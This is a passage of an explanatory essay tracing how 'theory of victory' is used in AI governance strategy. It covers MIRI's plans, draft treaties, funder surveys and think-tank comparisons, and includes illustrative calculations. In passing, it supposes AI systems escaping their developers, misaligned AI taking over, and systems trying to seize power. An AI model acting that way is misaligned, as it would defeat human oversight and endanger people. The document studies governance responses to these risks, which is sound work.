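These ratings are judgements that aren't based on probabilities. Barnett and Scher clearly prefer the Halt, but they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and don't rate the risk of lock-in as low in any scenario.

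The US National Project is the scenario closest to MIRI's old plan. In both, a leading project builds AGI, gains a decisive advantage and uses it to end the danger from everyone else. In 2017 MIRI thought a plan of this kind, carried out by a careful enough team, was the most likely way to succeed. Barnett and Scher call the national version reckless. They expect alignment may take decades, and a project in a race could not stop for that long. They still ask whether such a project could aim at one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, which would preserve the idea of building no more than the task requires.

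Barnett and Scher's Halt has up to three stages. The first, "acute risk mitigation", is the response to an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer, so "acute" has a much narrower meaning here than in 2017. A short pause of months or years follows, and then a moratorium that could last "years, decades, or centuries". Humanity could lift the moratorium once it had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher know that most governments do not want a halt, so they mainly ask for an Off Switch, the legal, technical and institutional means to impose one later.

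This reverses the order of events. In the old plan, a minimal AGI would end the acute risk period, and people would use the time that followed to finish solving alignment. In the new plan, governments secure that time by treaty, and nobody builds AGI until the alignment work is far enough along. Under both plans, people settle the long-term future only after the threat of a careless developer has gone.

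MIRI's researchers now apply the argument about careless developers to countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft agreement has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes one by one. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously, and a technical body would carry out inspections and monitoring. MIRI also describes steps countries might take toward the treaty. They would first jointly promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, while each tracked its own chips. They would then set up direct lines between officials and give advance notice of large training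 runs, and later test verification together before agreeing to the treaty. MIRI wrote a preliminary version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in response to people who wanted concrete proposals, including members of Congress.

This arrangement involves many institutions and requires a lot of coordination, so it looks much more like Critch's pivotal process than a pivotal act. As a last resort, member states could still use targeted cyber or military action against a project trying to build superintelligence. They would have to explain themselves publicly, limit the damage and stop when the project stopped. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, calls the arrangement a "defensive military coalition". Giving the power to stop others to a group of governments with rules, instead of a company, addresses much of Critch's worry about institutions but not the worry that rivals may strike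 first.

### The same idea in other words

MIRI developed these ideas almost without using the term "theory of victory", which appears in neither of its 2017 posts. The fundraiser post refers to "desired outcomes" and a "mainline" success scenario, and writers on pivotal acts talked of winning and of upsetting the gameboard. Scher and colleagues hope their agreement can serve as "an end goal for AI governance", and MIRI promises the world "breathing room" in its 2026 summary.

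Barnett and Scher come closest to this usage. They doubt that either Light-Touch or Threat of Sabotage clearly leads to "a victory state for humanity", which they define as low ongoing existential risk from advanced AI. They had evidently come across the full phrase "theory of victory", since it appears in their references, though only there, in the title of Katzke and Bullock's post. But the structure of their plan dates from 2017, so it did not come from the term. Their definition of victory is also closer to existential security than to a turning point, because it requires risk to stay low.

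### A ten-year treaty

Suppose nearly every country signs a treaty that halts the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, for ten years, and the treaty holds.

If victory means avoiding catastrophe, the treaty succeeds for as long as it is in force. Whether it counts as a victory therefore depends on when it is assessed, because a treaty that qualifies on its last day might not qualify a year later.

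The treaty does not bring existential security by itself, since ten years is far short of the hundreds or thousands that Katzke and Bullock had in mind. It would have to be followed by something durable, such as a permanent agreement with its own inspectors. A looser version of existential security requires only enough time to plan the future carefully, but people would have to finish planning within the decade.

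The treaty ends the acute risk period only if the danger has passed by the time the treaty lapses. Solving alignment would not be enough, because a careless developer could ignore the solution. Either the solution would have to be so cheap and obviously useful that everyone adopted it, or some institution would have to be able to stop developers who didn't use it.

The danger could even have grown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 59,000 over ten years. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall to about five chips after one year, less than one after three and a fifth of a chip after four. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by the fourth or fifth year inspectors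 would have to worry about ordinary PCs.

A treaty that halted only training, without the draft's limits on research, would let that progress continue, although it might slow if researchers could no longer run large experiments. Barnett and Scher list this as an open question.

Some invented numbers show how the meaning of victory affects what a funder should do. Let *d* be the chance of a catastrophe while the treaty is in force, perhaps because somebody cheats, and *L* the chance of one after it lapses. The chance of getting through both is:

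(1 − d)(1 − L)

Suppose the risk without any treaty is 30%, *d* is 3%, and a funder can pay for either better inspections or more safety research during the decade.

| What the funder pays for | *d* | *L* | No catastrophe during the treaty | No catastrophe during or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3% | 30% | 97% | 68% |
| Better inspections | 1% | 30% | 99% | 69% |
| Safety research | 3% | 25% | 97% | 73% |

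A funder who wants only to avoid catastrophe during the treaty should pay for inspections. One who wants to end the acute risk period should pay for the research, even though it won't help during the first ten years. One whose aim is existential security might pay for designing the permanent institution. The first row also shows that a treaty can fail to improve the final odds. If nobody uses the decade well, the chance of lasting survival is 68%, compared with 70% without a treaty, because cheating adds a risk and the original danger remains. The delay would still have some value because everyone would have had ten more years.

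Before a treaty exists, all of the funders have reason to pay for diplomacy and for ways to verify compliance. They would start to disagree when governments negotiated its terms, most of all about how the treaty should end.

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until the danger has passed, so they did not give it an expiry date. They suggest that before lifting it, governments might require a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Their agreement could also end too early, since any country could leave on 12 months' notice.

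The draft provides for a review every three years. On that schedule, governments in a ten-year treaty would meet in years three, six and nine, leaving one year after the last meeting to arrange a successor. An advocate who wants to end the acute risk period should press for the treaty to expire when certain conditions are met instead of on a fixed date, or at least for each review to test those conditions.

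Whether to limit research could be harder to settle. Suppose governments will sign quickly if the treaty doesn't restrict research on algorithms, and that cheaper training then raises *L* from 30% to 40%. The chance of getting through the decade is still 97%, but the chance of lasting survival falls to 58%. A negotiator who wants to avoid catastrophe for ten years should accept those terms, while one who wants to end the acute risk period should hold out for limits on research, even at some risk of getting no treaty.

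## How forum writers and a funder used the term to question strategy

Muehlhauser wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder of AI governance work, often couldn't tell whether reaching a goal would make things better or worse. Two years later, Open Philanthropy paid for a survey that asked experts for their theories of victory.

### A funder unsure which goals would help

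Muehlhauser's 2020 post opens with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The study impressed senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced legislation to help the former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads, and having fewer poorly guarded warheads was obviously an improvement.

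Few goals in AI governance looked clearly good. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make everyone richer and politics less hostile, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" because the funder doesn't know whether the effect is positive or negative.

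In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each. If harm is as likely as benefit, the grant produces no benefit on average, however high the stakes.

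A theory of victory can help identify the source of this uncertainty, though it doesn't remove it. If victory depends on careful American companies staying well ahead, rules that drive development abroad could be disastrous. If it depends on a worldwide treaty, the same rules might be a useful first step, since governments that already restrict their own companies give up less by signing.

In his 2021 essay on strategic clarity, Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had spent years trying to work out which goals were good, without clear progress. One commenter was surprised, having seen hardly any published work on the question, and proposed a goal that seemed safe, which was to make sure that people with influence over AI were well equipped to make good decisions. Muehlhauser replied that there was no consensus even on goals like that. Some people objected mainly that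 such a goal wouldn't be decisive, rather than that it would do harm. That objection requires some idea of victory, because a step can be decisive only in relation to an outcome.

### A question about missing theories

On 24 August 2022, a forum user called howdoyousay? asked *Where are the long-termist theories of victory / impact?*, a question about longtermism in general. The user, who was undecided between longtermism and work with nearer results, separated three claims: that the long run matters, that people can probably affect it, and that they have worked out how to do so and how to tell if they are failing. The user thought longtermists argued at length for the first two but said much less about the third.

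People who work on near-term problems can expect others to check their results within their own careers, while longtermists can promise results they will probably not live to see. The author thought this gave longtermists a greater duty to explain their plans, especially when asking others to change jobs or donate. The author considered some deference to leaders reasonable in a movement where a few people set the direction and others do the work, but thought those doing the work deserved more assurance about where the movement was going.

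The end state and causal claim in the military idea let people criticize a plan in advance, but howdoyousay? also wanted signs of failure that would show people when to move their effort elsewhere. A detailed theory of victory can provide these signs, which "muddle through and hope" lacks. If a plan needs the United States and China to agree on inspections within five years, and they have not begun to talk after four, its supporters have a reason to reconsider.

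The post listed some existing attempts, including two on AI governance, one on farmed animals and one on institutional decision-making. AI governance therefore had more to draw on than longtermism as a whole. The author proposed starting with perhaps one to three biosecurity measures that people could carry out soon, and building from there. The author used "theory of victory" and "theory of impact" interchangeably in the title and text, so a short account of why a few measures would help might have satisfied the request without describing an end state.

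The post drew six comments. One commenter thought the AI governance links already answered much of the question, and doubted that weak accountability mattered much when choosing between causes. The author replied that the difference between reducing a risk by 0.01% and by 0.001% was massive. The commenter answered that even if people overestimated their effect on AI risk tenfold, AI would still rank far above asteroids.

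The commenter's argument works for comparing causes, because dividing a very large benefit by ten can still leave a large one. But it doesn't help with Muehlhauser's problem, because dividing a project's expected effect by ten doesn't make it any clearer whether the project would help or harm.

The person who asked the question also suspected that theories of victory were "loitering around behind private Google Docs". The commenter wanted to see such documents too, and had found only whiteboard drawings at conferences and a few written ideas. The suspicion was partly right, since Muehlhauser had told the surprised commenter under the 2021 essay that people had done a fair amount of private work on intermediate goals over the years. That work had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions. Publishing it might not have produced agreement, but critics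 outside a small circle could have said which steps they doubted.

### The Rethink Priorities survey

A few weeks later, the think tank Rethink Priorities began asking people in the field for their theories of victory. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 (47%) responded. Rethink Priorities chose people it had reason to believe knew about longtermist AI governance. Michael Aird, who had summarised Ord's idea of existential security in 2020, and Max Räuker, who had co-written *What success looks like*, announced the survey on the forum on 17 March 2023.

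The survey defined a theory of victory as "the main, high-level 'plan'" a respondent would propose "for how humanity could plausibly manage the development and deployment of transformative AI", so "that we get long-lasting good outcomes". Unlike the other early definitions in AI governance, this one requires victory to last. It also requires a plan, so a prediction that things will turn out well would not qualify.

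Rethink Priorities also asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and what other goals they would suggest. It gave examples from global development, such as better or cheaper malaria vaccines, to show what level of detail it meant. The last two questions were about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and the date of transformative AI.

The announcement contained no results. Readers had to request access to a private online folder, the kind of barrier howdoyousay? had complained about, and follow a policy on sharing its contents. When one reader asked why, a member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that the report explained the reasons and that every request had been successful, generally within a day. The team later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the sharing policy. It now judged the risks and benefits differently,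 and so many people had evidently wanted to read the results that the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual access.

### Aird's tree of plans, goals and actions

Aird discussed the survey publicly in June 2023, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a podcast interview of about three and a half hours. He described five theories of victory that had come up in the survey or elsewhere:

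- An international regime of treaties and agencies monitors AI development and prevents unsafe projects.
- The United States, probably with allies, uses its influence to do the same.
- The leading companies come to prioritise safety, coordinate among themselves and promote standards that governments later turn into law.
- One laboratory builds a minimal aligned AGI and uses it to end the acute risk period.
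- Humanity muddles through, with many overlapping safeguards and institutions that adapt as they go.

The fourth is recognisably MIRI's 2017 plan, now called a "theory of victory". Aird disliked the phrase "pivotal act" because it suggested a single aggressive act, and thought such a system might instead help to set up a treaty or do alignment research. The fifth barely qualifies as a theory because, as Aird admitted, it has no specific plan that anyone can foresee. Critics therefore have few steps to challenge. All five would also need a lot of alignment research.

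Aird wanted people to arrange their thinking as a tree with three levels. The top level is a set of theories of victory, each with a weight. The middle level contains the intermediate goals that would help or harm each theory, and the bottom level contains the actions that would serve each goal. The weights should reflect where extra effort would make the most difference, so the theory most likely to succeed might deserve little weight if it would succeed without help.

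One goal can affect several theories of victory. Hardware that lets inspectors find AI chips and monitor their use would help both an American-led regime and an international one. The American export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips, probably helped the American-led regime. Aird thought they might have damaged the international one by increasing tension, though they might also have given the United States more leverage in negotiations. Making governments more aware of AI risk could damage the companies' own efforts if officials imposed rigid rules before anyone knew what worked.

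Timing also affects what people should do first. Aird thought a treaty was less likely to succeed in a big way than coordination among companies. But a treaty would take years to set up, while companies could change course quickly, so he wanted some people to start on a treaty immediately and stop if it looked hopeless in four years. howdoyousay? had asked for this kind of advance notice of failure.

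Aird proposed building a second tree from threat models, in which planners would look for steps to break instead of weak steps to strengthen. One of the hosts suggested that threat models would be more useful if disaster could happen in only a few specific ways, and that theories of victory would be more useful if success required something unusual. Aird roughly agreed, but recommended spending some time on both. He thought humanity would probably be all right, but only because people would do many things they were not yet doing.

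### Why ask for the plan as well as the goals?

A respondent's score for a goal combines two judgements: which plan the world should follow, and how much the goal would help that plan. If *w* is the weight on each theory of victory and *v* is the goal's value under it, the score is:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

In this invented example, two survey respondents, Anna and Ben, consider only an American-led regime and an international one. Anna puts 80% of the weight on the American regime, and Ben puts 80% on the international one. They give each goal's effects the same ratings on the survey's scale from −3 to 3.

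| Goal | Value to the American-led regime | Value to the international regime | Anna's score | Ben's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls on chips | 3 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Chips that inspectors can track | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A slightly better database of AI accidents | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The export controls and the database have the same average score, although the database is a mild improvement and the export controls would badly damage a plan that Ben supports. A funder could see from the spread of the scores that people disagree about export controls, but not why. The funder might then pay for research on the effects of export controls, about which Anna and Ben already agree. Their theories of victory would show that they disagree about whether to pursue a treaty, so research on whether a treaty could work would be more useful.

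Averages also favour goals that every plan can use, which is why trackable chips come first in the table. They may well deserve that place. But if one plan is much better than the others, the best goals may be ones that its opponents dislike.

A survey that asks only about separate measures can miss such conflicts. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 92 experts a list of 50 practices that AGI companies might adopt. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50. This result helps someone drafting a standard, who needs to know which practices are acceptable, but it doesn't establish whether the 50 together would be enough, or which matter most if a company will adopt only ten.

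Aird's survey was better suited to finding conflicts because it collected both plans and scores from the same people. But it had no question about how they would score each goal if the world followed a particular plan, so the answers can't fill in the middle columns of the table. An analyst could only compare the scores of people who favoured different theories.

With 107 people, that comparison would be weak. If respondents divided equally among five theories, each group would have about 21 members. Aird recalled that scores for the goals had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If scores varied as much within each group, two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 0.8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing every pair of groups on all 53 goals would take 530 comparisons, and about 26 would pass that test by chance alone.

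### What respondents favoured

Respondents were most enthusiastic about goals that several of the five theories could use. Aird picked out five from near the top:

- better security and monitoring for very large clusters of AI chips around the world;
- a stronger belief within top AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses extreme risks;
- more American and British government spending on security features in AI chips;
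- better coordination among those companies;
- a lower chance of conflict between great powers.

When asked for further ideas, people suggested creating independent organisations to audit AI companies and slowing progress in AI capabilities. They generally disliked the idea of more government spending on general AI research and development. Aird's team had expected this. It had included some goals that it thought were harmful, since other people were pursuing them.

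Aird also said that in a survey he and a colleague ran, apparently this one, people who work on AI risk gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by roughly 2042. He said the equivalent date for machine learning experts in general was about 2060. He didn't give the respondents' average estimate of existential risk or say how many of them favoured each theory of victory.

The question about goals asked how excited or worried respondents would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. They were to assume that it would spend the money as sensibly as usual, but not to treat its interest as evidence that the goal was good. A high score therefore meant that a respondent thought careful spending by this funder would probably help. The same respondent could still worry about a less careful organisation pursuing that goal.

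The team also asked how likely a fair amount of further research or debate was to change each answer, and the average response was near the middle of the scale. This question distinguishes confident disagreement, where a funder might arrange a debate to find out why people disagree, from shared uncertainty, where it might pay for research.

Aird found it notable that respondents agreed on some goals at all, because for a couple of years people in the field had tended to say that nobody knew what to do. He thought the results gave people "a mandate to go ahead" on a few things, after checking their particular plans with others. The results look more hopeful than Muehlhauser's 2021 report, which found very little agreement on which goals would do more good than harm, but the two are hard to compare. Muehlhauser was describing long discussions among experienced people about goals in general,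 while the survey's respondents were a larger group answering questions about one funder's spending.

### Who answered, and who did not

The 122 people who didn't respond might have had different views. Suppose 75 of the 107 respondents (70%) had favoured an international regime. Support among everyone the team contacted would then be 33% if none of the nonrespondents favoured one, and 86% if all of them did. The true figure would probably be well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where.

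Who gets surveyed also matters. Most people who specialise in reducing existential risk from AI do so because they already consider the risk serious. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about another survey in the field, noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates for somewhat similar questions. Specialists may give higher figures because they know more, or because people who find the risk negligible choose other careers, and surveying more specialists wouldn't show which explanation is right.

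The sample was better for finding out what the field believed. Aird estimated that roughly 100 people worked professionally on AI governance out of concern for existential risk, and another 300 or so on technical safety. For a field that small, 107 responses was a large number. But its members read the same essays and met at the same conferences, so they may have shared the same mistakes. Many also depended on Open Philanthropy for money, and some may have hesitated to tell a funder that their own kind of work was a poor investment.

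*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with people in the field, warns that interviewees who did not mention a view did not necessarily disagree with it, because not every view came up in every interview. The same caution applies to open-ended answers about theories of victory. Someone whose main plan is a treaty may also think that the companies could succeed by themselves, but not say so because the question asks for one main plan.

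One critic on LessWrong rejected the method altogether, arguing that people should choose intermediate goals by reasoning carefully backward from the final goal, and that a survey is no substitute. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find the right plan, since support from 107 people doesn't make a bad plan work. But a funder also needs to know which plans people are already following and where those plans conflict, and a survey is a sensible way to find out.

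### A survey taken just before ChatGPT

In a comment on the announcement, one of the survey's authors regretted that it predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022, and other events that had created new opportunities in policy. The author expected that readers might already notice "some odd omissions", but still thought the survey was a good second-level introduction to the field and was pleased that two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. A follow-up was possible in a year or two.

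Aird told Hear This Idea that almost all the responses came after the October export controls, which may have made people think more about chips. But he recalled that people at a fairly closed conference of AI strategists in September were already enthusiastic about such work. The responses came before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. Aird thought the collapse affected the funding available and how far people could rely on a strategy of helping well-meaning allies gain influence. Theories of victory that depend on trusting such allies should therefore have lost support.

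ChatGPT mainly changed what people could say in public. Aird had been surprised by how much respondents favoured advocacy, meaning efforts to spread concern about AI within companies and governments. By June 2023 the public was discussing those concerns anyway, and he guessed that a new survey would find more enthusiasm for advocacy. A list of goals can go out of date while the theories of victory behind it still apply. An international regime was still a possible end state in 2023, but its supporters had new ways to work toward it.

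### Use by funders

Open Philanthropy's commission is the clearest evidence that a funder took an interest in theories of victory. Aird called the funder a "hopeful user" of the results, and he wanted them to help it decide on grants. In April 2023, a month after the announcement, Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, the kind of list he had been unable to give in 2020. He wrote that much had changed since then, and named 12 policy goals that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome.

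The timing suggests that the survey might have changed Muehlhauser's mind, but the events that had made the survey look dated could also have done so. The forum copy of his list links to the survey, but another user posted that copy and introduced it with suggestions for further reading, so the link is poor evidence that Muehlhauser relied on the results. In October 2023 a post about how Rethink Priorities' research could inform people's grantmaking also linked to the survey, which shows only that someone still considered it useful to donors.

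Neither the survey announcement nor the comments on it mention a grant made or refused because of a theory of victory, whether by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or by other funders of work on AI risk, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Funders rarely publish all their reasons, so the term may have influenced decisions without any public record.

Rethink Priorities later commissioned *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a broad review of AI safety and governance. The review recommends projects and lists arguments for and against each. Its explanations of how each project would help appear under the older heading "theory of change".

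## How think tanks used the term to compare strategies

Aird wanted planners to weigh several theories of victory and look for goals that served more than one of them. From 2024, think tanks published similar comparisons. Their researchers list rival routes to a good outcome, state what each one assumes, and look for policies that would help whichever route the world follows. Katzke had already recommended testing strategies against several possible futures, and Maas had planned to compare 15 perspectives, but the series stopped.

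### Nine strategic visions

The widest of these comparisons, *Strategic Visions in AI Governance: Mapping Pathways to Victory*, covers nine routes. Delaney and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It is undated but probably appeared in early 2026, because IAPS lists it just before its takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit and next to a memo on a January 2026 chip export policy.

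Delaney and colleagues use "victory" in their subtitle, but their executive summary refers only to "strategic visions" and doesn't specify what would count as winning. They say a vision should address three dangers: misaligned AI systems taking over, competition over AI leading to war, and a small group using AI to concentrate power in its own hands. The third danger makes their standard higher than survival, since a dictator who prevented an AI takeover could satisfy Carlsmith's definition of victory but would do badly by theirs. Their standard is also looser than existential security in one respect, because it doesn't specify how long the risk must stay low.

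The nine visions differ in how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is, and how the great powers deal with one another. According to BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a course unit that uses the report, IAPS maps them on two axes, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed development. A single national project would sit in the centralised, government-run corner, and competition among many companies in the opposite corner. The axes leave out relations between the great powers, so an American project and a joint project of all the great powers could occupy the same point, although the American one would be much more likely to provoke a war.

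The report also colour-codes each vision's feasibility and its effect on each danger in a table, from red (infeasible or high-risk) through yellow to green. Delaney and colleagues call these ratings "subjective". A reader who accepts all of them still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if no vision succeeds. Vision A would cut the risk to 5% but has only a 10% chance of being achieved, while Vision B would cut it only to 20% but has a 60% chance.

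- Working for A leaves a risk of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%.
- Working for B leaves a risk of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%.

A colour-coded table might rate A green for risk and red for feasibility, and B yellow for both. Readers could not tell from the colours that B is the better choice, or that A would become the better choice if its chance of coming about rose to 40%.

Delaney and colleagues trace the disagreements between visions to "cruxes", factual uncertainties that affect which visions are achievable and desirable. Their examples include how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. Planners' views on the cruxes help determine which vision they choose, and that vision then guides their choice of policies. Identifying cruxes addresses a weakness of the Rethink Priorities survey, which could show that two people scored a goal differently but not why.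 If one of them thinks a treaty is hopeless because AI is advancing too fast, the two can debate the speed of AI progress rather than the treaty's merits.

### Better security and a larger American lead

Two policy objectives show how the method works. The first is better cybersecurity at AI developers, which Delaney and colleagues find desirable under almost all the visions, though for different reasons. If one government runs a single project, a thief who copies its model takes away the lead the project depends on. If many companies develop AI, the thief could be a criminal group with no interest in safety. Under a treaty, a country that had promised not to train a dangerous model could steal one. Supporters of all these plans can back the same security standard while still disagreeing about which plan is best.

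One plausible exception is the balance of power based on sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which better security could make less stable.

The other objective is a larger American lead over China, which Delaney and colleagues consider less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. In a vision that depends on the United States building powerful AI first, a one-year lead would let the leading developer spend six months testing a worrying system and still be ahead. With a three-month lead, the same tests would let a rival overtake it. In a vision where neither country should become strong enough to dictate to the other, a one-year lead is dangerous because it would give China reason to sabotage the American project or skip its own safety tests to catch up.

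The strength of this conflict depends on how much AI changes military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". If he is right, supporters of an American lead have the most to gain from a few extra months, and supporters of a balance have the most to fear from them. If AI changes military power slowly, those months matter less to both groups.

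Officials already face this choice when they write export rules. On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing exporters to sell Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China, provided they sell fewer than half as many there as in the United States. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, these sales would still dramatically improve China's capabilities. Anyone who relies on an American lead should count that as a loss. A supporter of a balance between the two countries might welcome the sales if they made China less afraid of falling behind, or oppose them if they made both countries race faster.

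### Three strategies and two unknowns

Convergence Analysis had published a smaller comparison with more definite advice on 11 December 2024. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, covers three strategies drawn from the literature and discussions with experts.

Under Cooperative Development, laws and international agreements help trustworthy developers stay ahead, and those developers use aligned AI to build defences and spread them through society before dangerous systems become common. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies nationalises its AI companies, formally or in effect, and races to build an aligned system strong enough to keep everyone else in check. Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop AI work above some level of capability until they have better safety methods and institutions.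 These three strategies roughly match defensive acceleration, leviathan and moratorium, which Convergence Analysis had proposed in June.

Martin, Bullock and Katzke distinguish their strategies from theories of victory. They define a strategy as what people should do now and in the next few years, and a theory of victory as an end state and the broad pathways to it. In June, Bullock and Katzke had counted the strategy as part of the theory of victory. Six months later, they moved most of the practical advice out of the theory of victory and compared strategies instead.

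They judge outcomes by a ranked list of priorities. The first is to avoid extinction and permanent futures of suffering, and the second is to avoid a lasting authoritarian regime. The third is to avoid making any unnecessary permanent choice of values, even good ones, so that people can keep improving them. These priorities would all fit Katzke and Bullock's earlier criteria, but a planner can also use the ranking to decide what to sacrifice first if no strategy can achieve everything.

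The comparison then depends on how long it takes to develop transformative AI and how difficult alignment is, both of which are unknown. Transformative AI here means a system that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment difficulty is rated from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At 4 to 7, experimental methods work, such as inspecting a model's internal workings for signs of deception. At 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new ideas or is impossible. The preferred strategies are roughly as follows.

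| Time until transformative AI | Easy alignment | Moderate difficulty | Very hard or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or in some cases Strategic Advantage | Moratorium, especially under ten years |
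| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

Cooperation works better when there is more time before transformative AI arrives, because laws, treaties and defensive technologies take years to spread. If alignment is easy but time is short, Martin, Bullock and Katzke worry most about misuse, which a single dominant project could restrain. If alignment is nearly impossible, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because anyone's system would try to seize power. Their example of an extremely short timeline was 2027, so anyone who still expects transformative AI in 2027 as of December 2026 should, on this analysis, take a moratorium seriously even if alignment looks easy.

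The table assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader had no prior preference among them, so it is not a ranking of what to campaign for. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic. Martin, Bullock and Katzke separately rank the strategies' feasibility by how likely the AI governance community is to persuade the relevant people. Cooperative Development comes first because governments had already set up AI safety institutes, summits and reporting requirements. Strategic Advantage comes second because states have often entered arms races. The moratorium, which they recommend in the most dangerous cases, comes last.

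Each cell also assumes that the planner knows the answer to both questions. A commenter objected that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, because misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. Suppose time is short, and alignment has an 80% chance of being easy and a 20% chance of being very hard. Suppose also that Strategic Advantage carries a 5% risk of catastrophe in the easy case and 90% in the hard one, while a successful moratorium carries 10% and 15%. The overall risk is then 22% for Strategic Advantage and 11% for a successful moratorium.

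- Strategic Advantage: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%
- Successful moratorium: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

The planner should prefer the moratorium even though alignment is probably easy. One of the paper's writers agreed that a calculation with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the table does, but said that a half-successful moratorium is the worst result because it would slow the most careful developers while others carried on, losing the chance to build defences first. If half of all attempts failed in this way, and each failure carried a 40% risk, the moratorium's total risk would be 0.5 × 11% + 0.5 × 40% = 25.5%, and Strategic Advantage would again be the safer choice. The decision can therefore depend on how likely a moratorium is to fail, which the table leaves out.

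### Changing or mixing strategies

A planner who cannot settle these questions might choose the strategy that is easiest to leave. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think this favours Cooperative Development, since governments can gradually tighten its controls into a moratorium or take over the leading companies. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because rivals who have joined an arms race have little reason to trust the country that started it. Moving from a moratorium to cooperation might work if governments can manage the sudden advance that could follow a pause, but moving to Strategic Advantage seems infeasible to them.

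Cooperative Development also covers very different plans. Buterin, whom Martin, Bullock and Katzke count among its supporters, wants private developers to build defensive technology with little central coordination. They also include a version they call "soft nationalisation", in which a few favoured companies work very closely with the government. That version is closer to Strategic Advantage than to Buterin's plan. They warn that national efforts at cooperation could turn into Strategic Advantage, especially if all the leading AI projects are in one country. They conclude by suggesting hybrid approaches, or triggers agreed in advance for governments to switch strategies.

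Dividing the strategies differently would therefore change the comparison. Soft nationalisation might have come out best on moderate timelines if Convergence had treated it as a separate strategy, and Cooperative Development would have looked less flexible without it. Elsewhere, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses three categories, Barnett and Scher use four, and Delaney and colleagues use nine. More categories can separate plans that a shorter list groups together, but they give the reader more ratings to check, and a government may still combine parts of several plans.

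### A standard offered as a theory of victory

Another approach starts with recommendations and builds up to a picture of success. In an Effective Altruism Forum post describing the situation as of September 2025, one writer proposed an "AI Governance Standard" modelled on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The writer argued that governments had received a huge number of recommendations about AI, with no shared account of how they fit together or what readiness for transformative AI would look like.

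The writer's team reviewed about 50 overviews from companies, governments, academics and civil society, and listed every measure they mentioned. They rewrote the measures at a similar level of detail, grouped them by purpose in three rounds and had six AI governance experts review the result. The groups gave three goals: creating safe transformative AI, ensuring that deployed systems are safe, and making society resilient to disruption. The writer suggested that these, with the nine subgoals below, could together be a theory of victory:

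1. develop the technical means to create safe AI;
2. establish best practices for creating it;
3. give regulators a view of what developers are doing;
4. increase government control of AI;
5. secure AI from bad actors;
6. give frontier developers incentives to build safe AI;
7. build resilience to disruption;
8. build resilience to catastrophe;
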